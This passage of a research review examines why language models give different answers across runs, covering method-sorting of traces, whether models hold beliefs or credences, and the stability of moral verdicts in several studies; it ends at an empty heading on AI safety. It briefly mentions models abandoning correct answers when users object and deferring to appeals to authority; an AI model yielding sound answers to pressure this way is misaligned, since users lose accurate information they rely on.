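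The size of the error depends mainly on the number of groups. If a program randomly assigned the 20 runs above to two groups of ten, the group labels would explain about 4 percent of the answer entropy on average. With ten X answers, ten Y answers and ten random groups of two, the labels would explain 47 percent on average, more than the real methods in the example. If every trace formed its own group, they would explain 100 percent. A sorting procedure that splits traces too finely, as the simple prompt did for Lee and colleagues, can therefore make the method seem to determine the answer.

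A permutation check measures how much of the share could be due to chance. A program keeps the method labels fixed, shuffles the answers among the traces, and recalculates the share, repeating this several thousand times. If the real share is no larger than the typical shuffled one, the labels have not predicted anything. The 20 runs above can be checked exactly, because there are only 184,756 ways to assign ten of them to method 1. Of these, 1,012 (about 0.5 percent) give a share at least as large as the real one, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Subtracting the 4 percent expected by chance from the estimate leaves a share of roughly 36 percent.

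The check is fair only if the researcher defines the groups before looking at the answers. A researcher who tries ten distance thresholds and keeps the one that gives the largest share would have to repeat that search in every shuffle.

Sample size also distorts simpler counts, because more traces reveal more methods. Fu and colleagues therefore compared equal numbers of traces. They kept the 441 of 500 problems on which both models had at least eight correct traces out of 32, drew eight of those from each model, and averaged over 10,000 draws. GRPO averaged 2.31 strategies per problem and the variant 2.68. To test the difference, they randomly swapped the two models' counts on each problem, and differences as large as the real one came up less than once in 10,000 times.

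### Evidence that the method affects the answer

An association between method and answer does not prove that one causes the other. A misreading of the question in the first line of a trace may lead to both an unusual method and an unusual answer. Researchers can remove this problem by assigning the method. If the share of X still depends on the assigned method, then the method, or at least the instruction to use it, affects the answer.

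An experiment by Lee and colleagues comes close to this test. GPT-5.2 wrote several plans for each of 469 problems, and a smaller model solved each problem many times under each plan. The researchers then took majority votes over 16 solutions, either all from one plan or four from each of four plans.

| Model | Vote accuracy, one approach | Vote accuracy, four approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% | 64.9% |
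| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 71.6% |

A single solution was equally likely to be correct in either kind of set, because both drew on the same plans. If answers did not depend on the plan, the votes would also have been equally accurate. The gap in vote accuracy means that solutions with the same plan tend to share mistakes, which solutions from other plans help to outvote. All three models are small by current standards, and the researchers chose problems that had several workable approaches. Their filter kept 33 percent of problems from a competition mathematics set and 49 percent from an olympiad set, but only 0.7 percent of school arithmetic problems. A difference in method is therefore rarely a plausible explanation for a changed answer on easy arithmetic.

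A model told to use a particular method may not use it. *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write a set of outlines for a problem and another to write a full solution from each. One of its examples is a game in which two players take 1 or 4 tokens from a pile. A trace whose outline called for dynamic programming (building the answer up from smaller cases) used it and reached the correct answer, 809. Another also reached 809 but did not follow its outline, which suggested graph theory, so the two correct traces do not show that dynamic programming and graph theory agree. Two more got stuck in loops. The researchers note that long traces give the model room to drift from its outline, which is one reason they cut the solutions short during training. Any test that assigns methods should therefore also label each finished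 trace with the method it used.

### Four ways two runs can compare

Comparing runs in pairs shows where the disagreement lies. The 20 runs in the example form 190 pairs.

| | Same answer | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same method | 65 pairs | 25 pairs |
| Different methods | 26 pairs | 74 pairs |

*Same method, same answer.* The method leads reliably to one answer, which may still be wrong.

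When responses sorted under the same method give different answers, the usual explanation is a slip, and slips tend to produce scattered answers. Yeo and colleagues looked at problems that a small base model solved in at most a quarter of its attempts. After GRPO, two responses to such a problem gave the same final answer only about 17 percent of the time. If the differing answers instead all match each other and no step is wrong, the sorting has probably grouped two methods as one, as it might with the two ways of counting conference days.

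Agreement between different methods is good evidence for an answer when many answers are possible and the methods share no assumption that could be false. When only two answers are possible, different methods often agree by chance. In the example, 18 of the 26 pairs of runs that reached the same answer by different methods include one of the two runs in which method 2 gave X, and those two runs may have reached method 1's answer through slips.

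The methods reading predicts that most disagreements come from runs that used different methods, and in the example 74 of the 99 disagreeing pairs do. This leaves open whether both methods are sound. On the conference question they are, and the runs disagree because the wording is ambiguous. If one method is invalid, the model has a misconception that affects only some runs, and averaging over runs would not reveal it as an error.

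Some pairs are hard to classify this way because their reasoning is nearly identical but their conclusions are opposite. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested eight models and model variants with documents that contradicted facts from their training. The study found 71 pairs of responses in which a model followed the document once and rejected it once on the same question. With phrases such as "the document says" removed, the reasoning in these pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs with the same conclusion and 0.140 for responses to unrelated questions. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the same facts about Tsutomu Seki, an amateur astronomer and guitar teacher, but it partly accepted the document's claim that he was a politician in one response and rejected it in the other.

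The two conditions used different prompts. In one, the model answered from memory and then received the document, and in the other, the prompt told it to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. That difference could explain why the conclusion changed. Similarity scores are also a weak measure of reasoning here, for the reasons Lee and colleagues give, since any two discussions of Seki will mention comets. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed noticeably when its answer changed, although only 12 pairs support this. In the three models that reveal their chain of thought, the chains differed more between opposite conclusions than the explanations shown to the user did (similarity of 0.709 against 0.787), mostly because of Gemini. A study of solution methods should therefore use the chain of thought, where it is available, rather than the explanation that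 follows it.

Whether the Seki responses share a method depends on how "method" is defined. If the method is to recall what is known about the person and then judge the claim, both responses use it and reach different verdicts, and neither contains a slip. If trusting the document and trusting memory count as different methods, the responses differ in method, but only in a single clause that summaries and embeddings are both likely to miss. Resampling from just before that clause would show whether it is a branch point.

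## What a model believes when its answer depends on the run

Sorting runs by solution method can explain why their answers differ, but it doesn't show what the model believes about the question, or whether it believes anything. There is a short argument that the model believes neither answer.

1. Whoever believes p is disposed to answer p on ordinary occasions.
2. Some ordinary runs of the model answer p and others answer not-p.
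3. So the model does not believe p.

"Ordinary" excludes occasions when a speaker is joking, lying or mishearing the question. For a model, an ordinary run uses the usual settings and a prompt that asks the question plainly, without telling the model to play a role. By the same reasoning, the model doesn't believe not-p either, so a model that splits 70/30 between A and B has no belief on the matter.

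Read strictly, the argument rules out too many beliefs. If a model names Paris as the capital of France in 999 runs out of 1,000 and Lyon in the other, it would be odd to deny that it believes the answer is Paris. The disposition must allow some exceptions, and the strength of the argument depends on which exceptions it allows.

### Slips and stored answers

A mathematician who believes that 7 × 8 = 56 may write 54 when she is tired, but the mistake doesn't mean she doubts the multiplication table. Other dispositions work the same way. For example, a fragile glass packed in foam is still fragile although it won't break when dropped. Someone who believes p is therefore disposed to answer p unless something interferes. If every B run on the 70/30 question contains a slip, the B runs result from interference, and the argument fails.

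However, this defence works only if the model had the belief before the slip. The mathematician remembers that 7 × 8 = 56, but until she multiplies two six-digit numbers, she has no belief about their product, only a reliable method and a disposition to form the right belief. A reasoning model starting a 100-step problem is in much the same position. In that case, the defence shows that the model can solve the problem, but not that it believed the answer before the run.

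Some answers seem to be settled before the reasoning starts. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimated a model's prior belief from the probability it gave each option of a multiple-choice question without reasoning. When a model strongly favoured one option, its chain of thought usually ended with that option, whether or not it was correct. The chain was also shorter and included less about why the other options were wrong. When the model had no strong favourite, its answer was more likely to change.

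Reasoning also helped most on questions that models are unlikely to have memorised. It raised OLMo2-7B's accuracy on algebra problems from 24 to 53 percent, but lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on commonsense questions from 71 to 69 percent. All the models were small, and none was a reasoning model. Wan and colleagues also compared answers with and without reasoning, not repeated runs, so their results only suggest that answers vary from run to run mostly where the prior answer is weak.

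The mathematician would also accept a correction. To test a model for the same behaviour, a researcher could point out the faulty step in a B run and count how often the model then arrives at A. Models sometimes abandon correct answers when a user objects, so the test needs a control in which the researcher objects to a sound step in an A run. If the model changes its answer equally often in both cases, the changes are not evidence that the B answers were slips.

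### Why answer frequency is not a degree of belief

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in A does not fully believe A, so the argument's conclusion would be true of them but harmless. The same may not hold for the 70/30 model, even though the numbers match.

How often a model gives an answer across runs need not match its confidence in that answer. A person who is 70 percent sure of A answers A every time, and is right to do so. If that confidence is accurate, always answering A is correct 70 percent of the time, while answering A on 70 percent of occasions and B on the rest would be correct only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Answers can also vary without any uncertainty behind them, as when a faulty pocket calculator shows the wrong digit on 30 percent of attempts.

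Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) draw this distinction formally in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. A credence is the probability that an answer is correct, given the believer's uncertainty about the world. The distribution of generated answers is also probabilistic, but its randomness comes from how a program samples tokens. They call the assumption that the two distributions coincide "sampling faithfulness", and point out that methods that measure uncertainty by agreement between samples usually rely on it without stating it.

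A model could have partial beliefs and give different answers across runs without the frequency of an answer matching the model's credence in it. Suppose that each run ends with its own credence in A, that these credences average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that each run gives the answer with the higher credence. If the credences are roughly normally distributed, about 69 percent of runs will have a credence above one half and so answer A, even though the average credence is 0.55.

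### A definition that makes frequency a credence

The strongest case for reading credence off a model's answers comes from Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*. They propose the Minimal Assent Connection, which defines a model's credence in p by how readily it agrees when asked "Is it the case that p?" If as(p) is the total probability of all the ways of agreeing, such as "yes" and "sure", and ds(p) is the total probability of all the ways of disagreeing, then

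cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Hofweber and colleagues use the question alone to calculate how likely a model is to agree or disagree. They divide the probability of agreement by the sum of the two, which leaves out evasive replies such as a refusal to discuss the topic. A reasoning model answers only after a long trace, so the natural extension is the number of runs that agree divided by the number that either agree or disagree. On a yes-or-no question that splits 70/30, this gives a credence of 0.7 in the more common answer.

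Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider nearly the same formula and reject it because it ignores words such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to p. For example, if a model says "yes" with probability 0.10, "no" with probability 0.01 and "unsure" the rest of the time, the formula gives it a credence of 0.91. Hofweber and colleagues leave such words out deliberately. They think a model's expressions of certainty ought to match its credence, which one can check only if credence is defined without them. That is a good reason for excluding "I am quite sure that p", but it doesn't explain why a model that is almost always unsure should count as 91 percent confident.

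Keeling and Street also object that answer frequencies depend on settings the user chooses, such as the temperature, whereas a belief stored in the model's parameters shouldn't change with those settings. They suggest measuring at the temperature used in training, usually 1, and sampling from all tokens. Even then, they say, nobody has identified a mechanism that would make answer frequencies track credences.

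Another limit, which Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, is that the definition covers only revealed belief, meaning belief as expressed in answers. It would therefore count a model that had learned to lie as believing its lies.

Credences should also be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Hofweber and colleagues support this with an argument by the philosopher James Joyce that for any incoherent credences, some coherent alternative is closer to the truth whatever the facts turn out to be. The shares of all answers to a question add up to 1 automatically, as do the shares of a die's outcomes, so only comparisons between related questions are informative. If a model answers that it will rain in 70 percent of runs, it should answer yes in about 30 percent of runs when asked whether it will stay dry.

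Matta and colleagues tested such relations with two-step factual questions. If a model can name the birthplace of a film's director, it should be at least as confident when the question already identifies the director. They measured confidence as the share of 16 runs that gave the same answer. Confidence was higher on the two-step question 31 percent of the time. This is evidence against treating these shares as coherent degrees of belief, but some of the reversals must be sampling noise. If a model gives an answer 70 percent of the time, the answer's share will differ by about 13 percentage points on average between two batches of 16 runs of the same prompt.

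### Stated confidence and frequency over runs

If answer frequencies measured belief, a model's stated confidence should match them. Matta and colleagues compared three measures in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model, running each of 1,500 factual questions 16 times at temperature 0.5. The measures were the probability the model stated when asked if its own answer was correct, a score derived from the probabilities it gave to the words "true" and "false" when asked to check the answer, and the share of runs that gave the same answer.

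| Measure of confidence | Calibration error | Chance that a correct answer scores above a wrong one | Excess over 1 when confidence is summed across a question's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.778 | 0.559 | 5.06 |
| "True" against "false" | 0.700 | 0.596 | 4.13 |
| Share of runs that agree | 0.251 | 0.825 | 0 (by construction) |

The calibration error is the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. The model's stated probabilities were almost all near 0 or 1, mostly near 1, while the share of runs that agreed ranged from very low to unanimous. A run therefore often reported near certainty in an answer that few other runs gave. The last column gives the sum of the stated probabilities for competing answers to a question. This sum should be at most 1, but it averaged about 6, so the model must typically have been almost certain of about six different answers to the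 same question.

The share of agreeing runs is therefore a much better predictor of whether an answer is correct. This makes it useful for deciding whether to rely on an answer, but a measure can predict correctness without being the model's credence. The study's evidence is also narrow, because the questions were hard for this model, which seems to have answered only about a fifth of them correctly. A better-informed model might show less of a mismatch.

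A model's stated confidence also varies by chance. Keeling and Street note that a model samples its confidence report as it samples any other text, so a single report may misstate the model's credence even if it has one. They suggest asking many times. If 100 reports cluster between 93 and 97 percent, the model is plausibly about 95 percent sure. But the model would have to give each report before committing to an answer. Asking it to assess its own answer in each run, as Matta and colleagues did, mostly measures how convincing it found that run's reasoning.

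### One number behind sixteen answers

Another way to tell whether a model has beliefs is to ask whether attributing them helps predict its behaviour, an approach philosophers call interpretationism. Smolin and Wilder (2026) start from this approach in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They tested whether a single number per case, read as a degree of belief, could predict a model's responses to 16 different prompts about that case.

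The study used 500 cases from each of three areas. The model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Three of the 16 prompts asked how likely this was, and the other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Most decision prompts included a rule. For example, one told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20 percent, another offered a bet that won four points or lost one, and a third treated a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. All three rules imply the same 20 percent threshold for someone who cares only about the average outcome.

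Smolin and Wilder assumed that the chance of a "yes" decision rises with the degree of belief z according to

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z)),

where P is the probability of "yes", and α and β are numbers fitted for each prompt. They estimated z for new cases from the three likelihood ratings alone and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked between 80 and 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly. Weaker models did much worse. Adding a second number per case or allowing more flexible curves didn't improve the predictions. In the strongest models, a formula fitted to two kinds of rule also predicted decisions under the third.

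Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubted that bets could reveal a model's beliefs, because a model can't receive the payment and may not want it. Smolin and Wilder's bets used imaginary points, and weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent rule. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they examined in detail, came close to the intended threshold under every kind of rule. This shows that Terra can apply roughly the same estimate across different descriptions of a decision, though not that it wants points.

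The formula also shows how much frequency and belief can differ. The parameter β measures how sharply decisions change as belief rises. The table below uses invented values of β and a threshold of 0.5.

| β | Share of "yes" runs when the belief is 0.7 | Belief that produces 70% "yes" runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 98.6% | 0.54 |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 0.51 |

A model's answer frequency equals its degree of belief only in the first row. Smolin and Wilder found that decisions became sharper as models became more capable, so a 70/30 split from a strong model probably means its belief is very close to the threshold. Answer frequencies are therefore least like degrees of belief in the models that most resemble believers.

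Smolin and Wilder's results seem to conflict with those of Matta and colleagues on stated confidence. Smolin and Wilder found that, in the strongest models, a single stated probability recovered over 90 percent of the predictive performance available from all the other responses. The results probably differ because the questions did. Smolin and Wilder asked for the probability of an outside event, such as a patient's illness, while Matta and colleagues asked the model to judge an answer it had just given. The models also differed, and Smolin and Wilder's main measure tests whether the model ranks cases consistently, so it would not detect stated probabilities that were all too high.

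### Models and instances

The argument from variation assumes that a single believer gives all the answers. If each instance (the model plus one context, including the reasoning written so far) is a separate believer, then a run that ends in A and one that ends in B involve two believers who disagree. An instance with a finished trace usually gives the same answer if asked again, because the trace largely determines it. Such an instance can meet the condition that a believer in p ordinarily answers p, even though the model as a whole does not.

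Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's reported probability depends on the particular reasoning that precedes it. They asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about 30 cases in each area, without asking for a number, and sampled five pieces of reasoning per case. They then continued each piece five times with a request for a probability, which gave 25 reports per case and 750 per model and area. About half of the variance among the reports on a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

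Because the shared reasoning accounts for half of the variance, the typical difference (root mean square) between two reports that share their reasoning is about 30 percent smaller than between two that don't. The other half arose after the shared reasoning, partly because the prompt for a probability also asked for reasoning first, which gave each continuation a chance to change course. These instances were therefore only partly settled. The proportion doesn't indicate how much the reports varied, since half of the variance could be a spread of one percentage point or of twenty.

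Smolin and Wilder also sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and gave all 16 prompts after each. They then predicted one group of responses from the other, using evidence from either the same reasoning or different reasoning about the same case. Evidence from the same reasoning usually gave better predictions, sometimes by a wide margin. But evidence from different reasoning was still useful, and Smolin and Wilder conclude that instances of one model tend to have similar beliefs.

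Instances of a model can reach similar judgements about a case without the model already having a belief about it. Two doctors from the same medical school who read the same patient's notes will often reach similar judgements, although neither had an opinion about the patient beforehand. Two instances likewise share the patient's details and the model's general knowledge of kidney disease, which is enough for every run to rate a 70-year-old with diabetes as higher risk than a healthy 25-year-old. The model's standing belief would then be that age and diabetes raise the risk, while each instance forms its own belief about the patient.

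Smolin and Wilder's evidence on instances comes from only two models, neither of them among the strongest they tested. They also wrote the reasoning prompt themselves, so the results may not apply to the much longer chains that reasoning models write unprompted.

Attributing beliefs to instances rather than to the model changes what counts as inconsistency. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish systems that break the norms of rationality from systems to which those norms don't apply, such as toasters. One such norm forbids believing p and not-p at the same time. If the model is the believer and each run reports one of its full beliefs, then a model that answers A in one run and B in another breaks this norm. If each instance is a separate believer, neither breaks the norm by disagreeing with the other, just as two people don't when they disagree.

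However, every new token changes the context, so under a strict reading of "instance", a single trace would contain thousands of believers, each lasting a fraction of a second. It is more natural to count a whole conversation as one believer whose opinions develop. But two runs that diverge after 1,000 identical tokens would share a history up to that point, which has no close parallel in human life. Smolin and Wilder mention an intermediate possibility, that beliefs belong to the model while it plays a particular persona. Their method could test this by comparing runs that have the same persona but different reasoning.

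### Looking for the belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein would look for beliefs in the model's internal activity as well as in its answers. They propose four requirements, each a matter of degree, for an internal representation to count as a belief. It must be accurate, meaning mostly correct on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer. It must be coherent, meaning logically consistent and unchanged when someone rephrases a sentence. It must be uniform, working the same way across subjects, and the model must use it when producing its output.

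After the model reads the question and before it writes anything, its internal state is the same in every run, apart from rounding errors. A representation of the answer at that point would therefore be a property of the model, not of one run. The requirement that the model use the representation suggests a test. A researcher could alter the representation so that it marks A as false, run the question 100 times and count the answers. If the share of A fell from 70 to 30 percent, the representation would influence the answer without determining it. If the share stayed at 70 percent, the representation would fail the requirement and the answer would have to come from somewhere else.

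Finding the right representation is difficult. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an earlier experiment in which they tested probes for a model's beliefs. On one set of common facts, the probes identified true statements with over 80 percent accuracy. When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had apparently learned something that only coincided with truth in the original sentences. A probe that shows a firm belief in A before the run could be wrong in the same way.

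Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave open how a model's beliefs at different times should relate to one another. They note that a standard model starts every conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. A person who says A on Monday and B on Tuesday has either changed their mind or forgotten something, but a model that says A in one run and B in another has done neither.

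### Five candidates for what the model believes

Different accounts of what the model believes suit different kinds of question.

If the B runs are slips, like the tired mathematician's, the modal answer is the natural choice for the model's belief. It is much less convincing on the conference question, because calling 7 the model's belief would turn the runs that answer 8 into errors although their working is sound. The modal answer is also less reliable when the runs scatter. If 16 runs give six different answers, the most common one may appear only four or five times, and a second batch could easily have a different most common answer.

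Treating the distribution of answers across runs as a degree of belief works best when the model does not know the answer and is guessing. If it gives ten different birth years for an obscure painter, calling it very unsure fits both the spread and the low accuracy. This account fails on long calculations. A model that slips in 30 percent of its runs on a long multiplication would count as 70 percent sure of the product, although it might follow every rule of multiplication without hesitation and accept the correction as soon as someone showed it the slip.

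Treating each run's conclusion as its belief fits the conference question best. Someone talking to a run that counted both end days can ask why it answered 8, get a relevant explanation, and predict what it will say if asked how many days of meals to order. During that conversation, the conclusion functions as beliefs normally do. This account is harder to accept when a run makes up a fact. Matta and colleagues' results suggest that a model can be nearly certain of six incompatible answers in separate runs, and calling each of them a belief would mean counting confident inventions as beliefs.

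One could also define a model's belief as the answer it would endorse after comparing its own runs. A careful person who finds two different totals in their notes will check both before giving an opinion. On the conference question, a model that saw both traces would probably notice that they count days differently and say that the conference lasts 8 days if both end days count and 7 otherwise. This answer is better than either original and removes the disagreement.

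The weakness of this account is that the comparison is itself a run, so its result can vary too. If 95 percent of comparisons favour A, two of them will agree about 90 percent of the time, and the model appears to have a settled view. If the comparisons still split 70/30, they do not establish a belief. The result may also depend on the order of the traces or on how many support each answer, so a fair test would show one trace for each answer, in both orders. Even if every comparison favours the same answer, the model may have already held that view or may have formed it during the comparison.

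The last possibility is that the model believes nothing. This is the conclusion of the original argument, and it is most plausible for judgement calls like the résumé case. Hofweber and colleagues give a more general reason for denying that some models have beliefs. A false belief is defective because it is false, but the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective only if they predict it badly. They think training that rewards truthfulness can change this. By the same reasoning, RLVR would give a model a standard of truth on questions with an answer key, but not on whether to interview a middling candidate.

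Herrmann and Levinstein warn against inferring too much from a system's training objective. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, yet humans often track the truth because it helps them do that. This is a strong reply to the claim that a text predictor can't represent facts. It is weaker against Hofweber and colleagues, who grant that the model may represent the world accurately but ask whether accuracy is the purpose of its internal states.

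Keeling and Street consider it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. Smolin and Wilder's results have since strengthened the case for capable models. They show that a number estimated from a model's likelihood ratings predicts whether the model will accept a bet on a patient's illness, which would be surprising if the model believed nothing about the patient. A sceptic can reply, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, that this number just conveniently summarises the model's behaviour. But even as a summary, it distinguishes a patient the model would screen in every run from one it would screen in seven runs out of ten, and the claim that the model believes nothing does not.

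## Stability on ethical questions and judgement calls

Run-to-run variation can mean something different on ethical questions and judgement calls than on mathematics problems, because there is no answer key for which of two patients should receive a kidney or whether to interview a middling job candidate.

Error-incoherence is undefined when a question has no correct answer, because bias can't be measured. Researchers can still report how often two runs reach different verdicts, but not what share of the model's error this represents. Slips are also harder to identify. A run that misreads the facts of a dilemma has made a mistake, but giving loyalty more weight than honesty is not a mistake in the same way as dropping a minus sign.

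RLVR never rewarded one verdict on an ethical dilemma over another, although habits learned on checkable questions could still carry over. But developers can train a stance directly, for example by rewarding responses that human raters prefer or that follow a written policy. A model trained to stay neutral on abortion will decline to take sides in almost every run. This consistency shows that the training worked, but it isn't evidence that the model weighed the arguments. A model whose answers split evenly on a balanced dilemma may be describing the dilemma accurately. So while steadier answers are usually better in arithmetic, they are not necessarily better on ethical questions.

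### Verdicts on everyday conflicts

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how stable models' moral judgments are, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models had to blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. None of the four reasoned at length, because the standard prompt asked for the verdict first and a one-paragraph explanation afterwards.

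On 200 of the posts, the researchers collected 15 verdicts per post from each model at temperature 0.4 and computed normalised entropy, which is entropy divided by its maximum for five options. It is 0 when all runs agree, 0.43 when they split evenly between two verdicts, and 1 when all five verdicts are equally common. The table also shows how often three runs on the full set of posts disagreed, and how often verdicts changed when the researchers changed the prompt format but not the post. One format had the model explain itself before giving a verdict, and the other moved the instructions to the system prompt, which holds standing instructions.

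| Model | Normalised entropy | Three runs not unanimous | Changed with explanation first | Changed with instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.043 | 3.9% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.055 | 6.2% | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.093 | 9.8% | 30% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.157 | 13.4% | 27% | 19% |

For scale, a dilemma on which a model split 93 to 7 between two verdicts would score about 0.157. GPT-4.1 gave the most repeatable verdicts of the four models, yet moving its instructions changed 39 percent of them. The last two columns come from only 100 posts, which the researchers chose to include equal numbers of four verdicts, so hard cases are more common there than on the forum. Even so, a verdict that holds over repeated runs in one format and changes in another is poor evidence that the model has a position on the dilemma.

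The researchers also rewrote each post in 11 ways. Trivial edits changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, added cues about who was to blame changed 10.8 percent, and retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 percent. Verdicts flipped more often on posts with higher baseline entropy. To avoid using the same run twice, the researchers computed entropy from 14 of the 15 runs and counted flips against the remaining one. The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, although the paper's abstract gives a higher range of 0.37 to 0.71. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that rewording changes the verdict in ambiguous cases.

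Much of this correlation would appear even if rewording had no effect, because a model with a divided verdict often changes its answer when run again. If a model splits 65/35 between two verdicts on a post, the normalised entropy is 0.40, and two runs on the unchanged post would differ 45 percent of the time. The fitted curves put the flip rate at that entropy between 35 and 55 percent, about what repetition alone would produce. At an entropy of 0.05, repetition would change only about 3 percent of verdicts, but the curves give 15 to 25 percent. On this rough comparison, rewording matters most for verdicts that looked stable.

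Reasoning models appear only in a smaller test, with o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. Their verdicts flipped 19.4 percent of the time, compared with between 22 and 28 percent for the ordinary models when only the prompt format changed. The test did not repeat identical prompts, so the 19.4 percent includes whatever run-to-run variation these models have. The researchers searched the readable traces of three of the models for places where the model rechecked its conclusion. Posts that prompted rechecking under all three prompt formats kept the same verdict across formats 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for posts that never did. When one model rechecked, the others rechecked on the same post 85.2 percent of the time, so rechecking is probably more a sign of a hard dilemma than a cause of instability.

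### Who should get the kidney

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 newer models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. Each configuration read about two patients who needed the same treatment and were identical except that Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or harmed their health in some other way. The models rated how responsible Patient B was for the behaviour, for the illness and for missing out on treatment. In a second set of scenarios, they also chose whether to treat Patient A, treat Patient B or decide randomly.

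Each configuration ran ten times per condition at temperature 1. The median share of the most common answer across configurations ranged from 63 to 84 percent, depending on the question. Both extremes came from ratings of Patient B's responsibility for their own behaviour, with 84 percent on a five-point scale and 63 percent on a seven-point scale in the second set of scenarios. The number of options probably explains part of the difference. This measure also counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different answers, so a model could agree in every run and still score 63 percent.

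Hosseini and colleagues compare these figures with chance baselines of 20 percent for five options and 14 percent for seven. Those baselines are too low for ten runs, because small samples inflate the modal share. Ten random picks would give an average modal share of about 38 percent with five options and 32 percent with seven. The models were well above these levels, but by less than the published comparison suggests.

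The models' choices between the patients were more uniform, and very different from people's. In the human study that the researchers adapted, 67.6 percent of people gave the kidney to Patient A, while the models chose to decide randomly in 82.6 percent of trials. In a follow-up test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the random option in every trial, whether it was labelled "decide randomly", "flip a coin", "leave it to chance" or "decline to choose". Both were therefore perfectly consistent, unlike a model that picks Patient A in some runs and Patient B in others.

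This consistency could come from a principle or from a trained habit of avoiding judgements that look discriminatory. Hosseini and colleagues favour the first explanation. They collected 450 decisions with written reasoning from five configurations. In 279 of them, the model rated Patient B as highly responsible but still chose randomly, and 97 percent of those responses acknowledged the responsibility and then set it aside on grounds of fairness. This shows that the verdict and its justification recur together, but training could still be the source, since it can teach a justification as readily as a verdict. The researchers also describe their keyword-based classification of the reasons as coarse.

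The experiment's design also accounted for some of the uniformity. In each run, a model answered a series of scenarios in a single session, with its earlier answers still in the context. When the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, the share of random decisions fell from 83 to 64 percent.

Turning reasoning on raised the share of random decisions from 81.5 to 88.0 percent across the seven models tested with and without it. Two models account for most of the change. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose Patient A in 32.8 percent of trials without reasoning and 1.7 percent with it, and GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell from 58.9 to 46.1 percent. The other five chose Patient A in at most 5 percent of trials, with or without reasoning.

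With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose Patient A in only 1.7 percent of runs, so its runs must have been nearly unanimous on this point, with two runs of the same condition differing at most 3.4 percent of the time. Without reasoning, the share was 32.8 percent, which leaves the rate of disagreement much less certain. If the model chose Patient A every time in a third of the conditions and never in the rest, its runs never disagreed about Patient A. If it chose Patient A in a third of the runs of every condition, two runs of the same condition differed on this 44 percent of the time.

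Reasoning changed the average answer as well as the spread. On a five-point scale, it raised the average rating of Patient B's responsibility for the illness by 0.36 points and for missing out on treatment by 0.56 points. A model whose answers vary less with reasoning may therefore be settling on a different answer from the one it gave without reasoning.

### Several ethical theories in one trace

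A model's verdict on a dilemma may vary between runs partly because the model considers several angles and chance affects which one comes last. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, measured how often the angle changes. They gave GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B 1,200 moral scenarios and required four reasoning steps for each. Another language model then scored each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical theories, including ones based on duties, consequences and character.

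The top-scoring theory changed from one step to the next 55.4 to 57.7 percent of the time, depending on the model. Only 16.4 to 17.8 percent of traces kept the same theory on top throughout. These figures probably overstate how much the reasoning changed direction. The top theory most often received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small change in scoring could put another theory on top. The prompt for the third step also included an instruction to consider multiple perspectives, and all three models shifted towards consequences at that step.

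The study collected one trace per scenario, so it does not measure variation between runs. A model could consider duties, then consequences, then character in every run and always reach the same verdict. The finding makes it plausible that different runs end on different considerations, but showing this would require repeated runs and a check of whether the ethical theory used in the final step predicts the verdict.

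Huang and colleagues tested more directly how firmly models hold their verdicts, challenging 40 traces from Llama and Qwen with three kinds of persuasion each. Traces that had switched between ethical theories ended in a changed or modified judgement in 88.3 percent of challenges, compared with 68.3 percent for traces that had kept to one. However, appeals to authority moved at least 95 percent of both groups, which reflects the models' deference more than their ethics. The groups differed clearly only when the argument recast the case in terms of consequences, which moved 80 percent of the traces that had switched theories and 40 percent of the others.

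### Open-ended questions about AI safety

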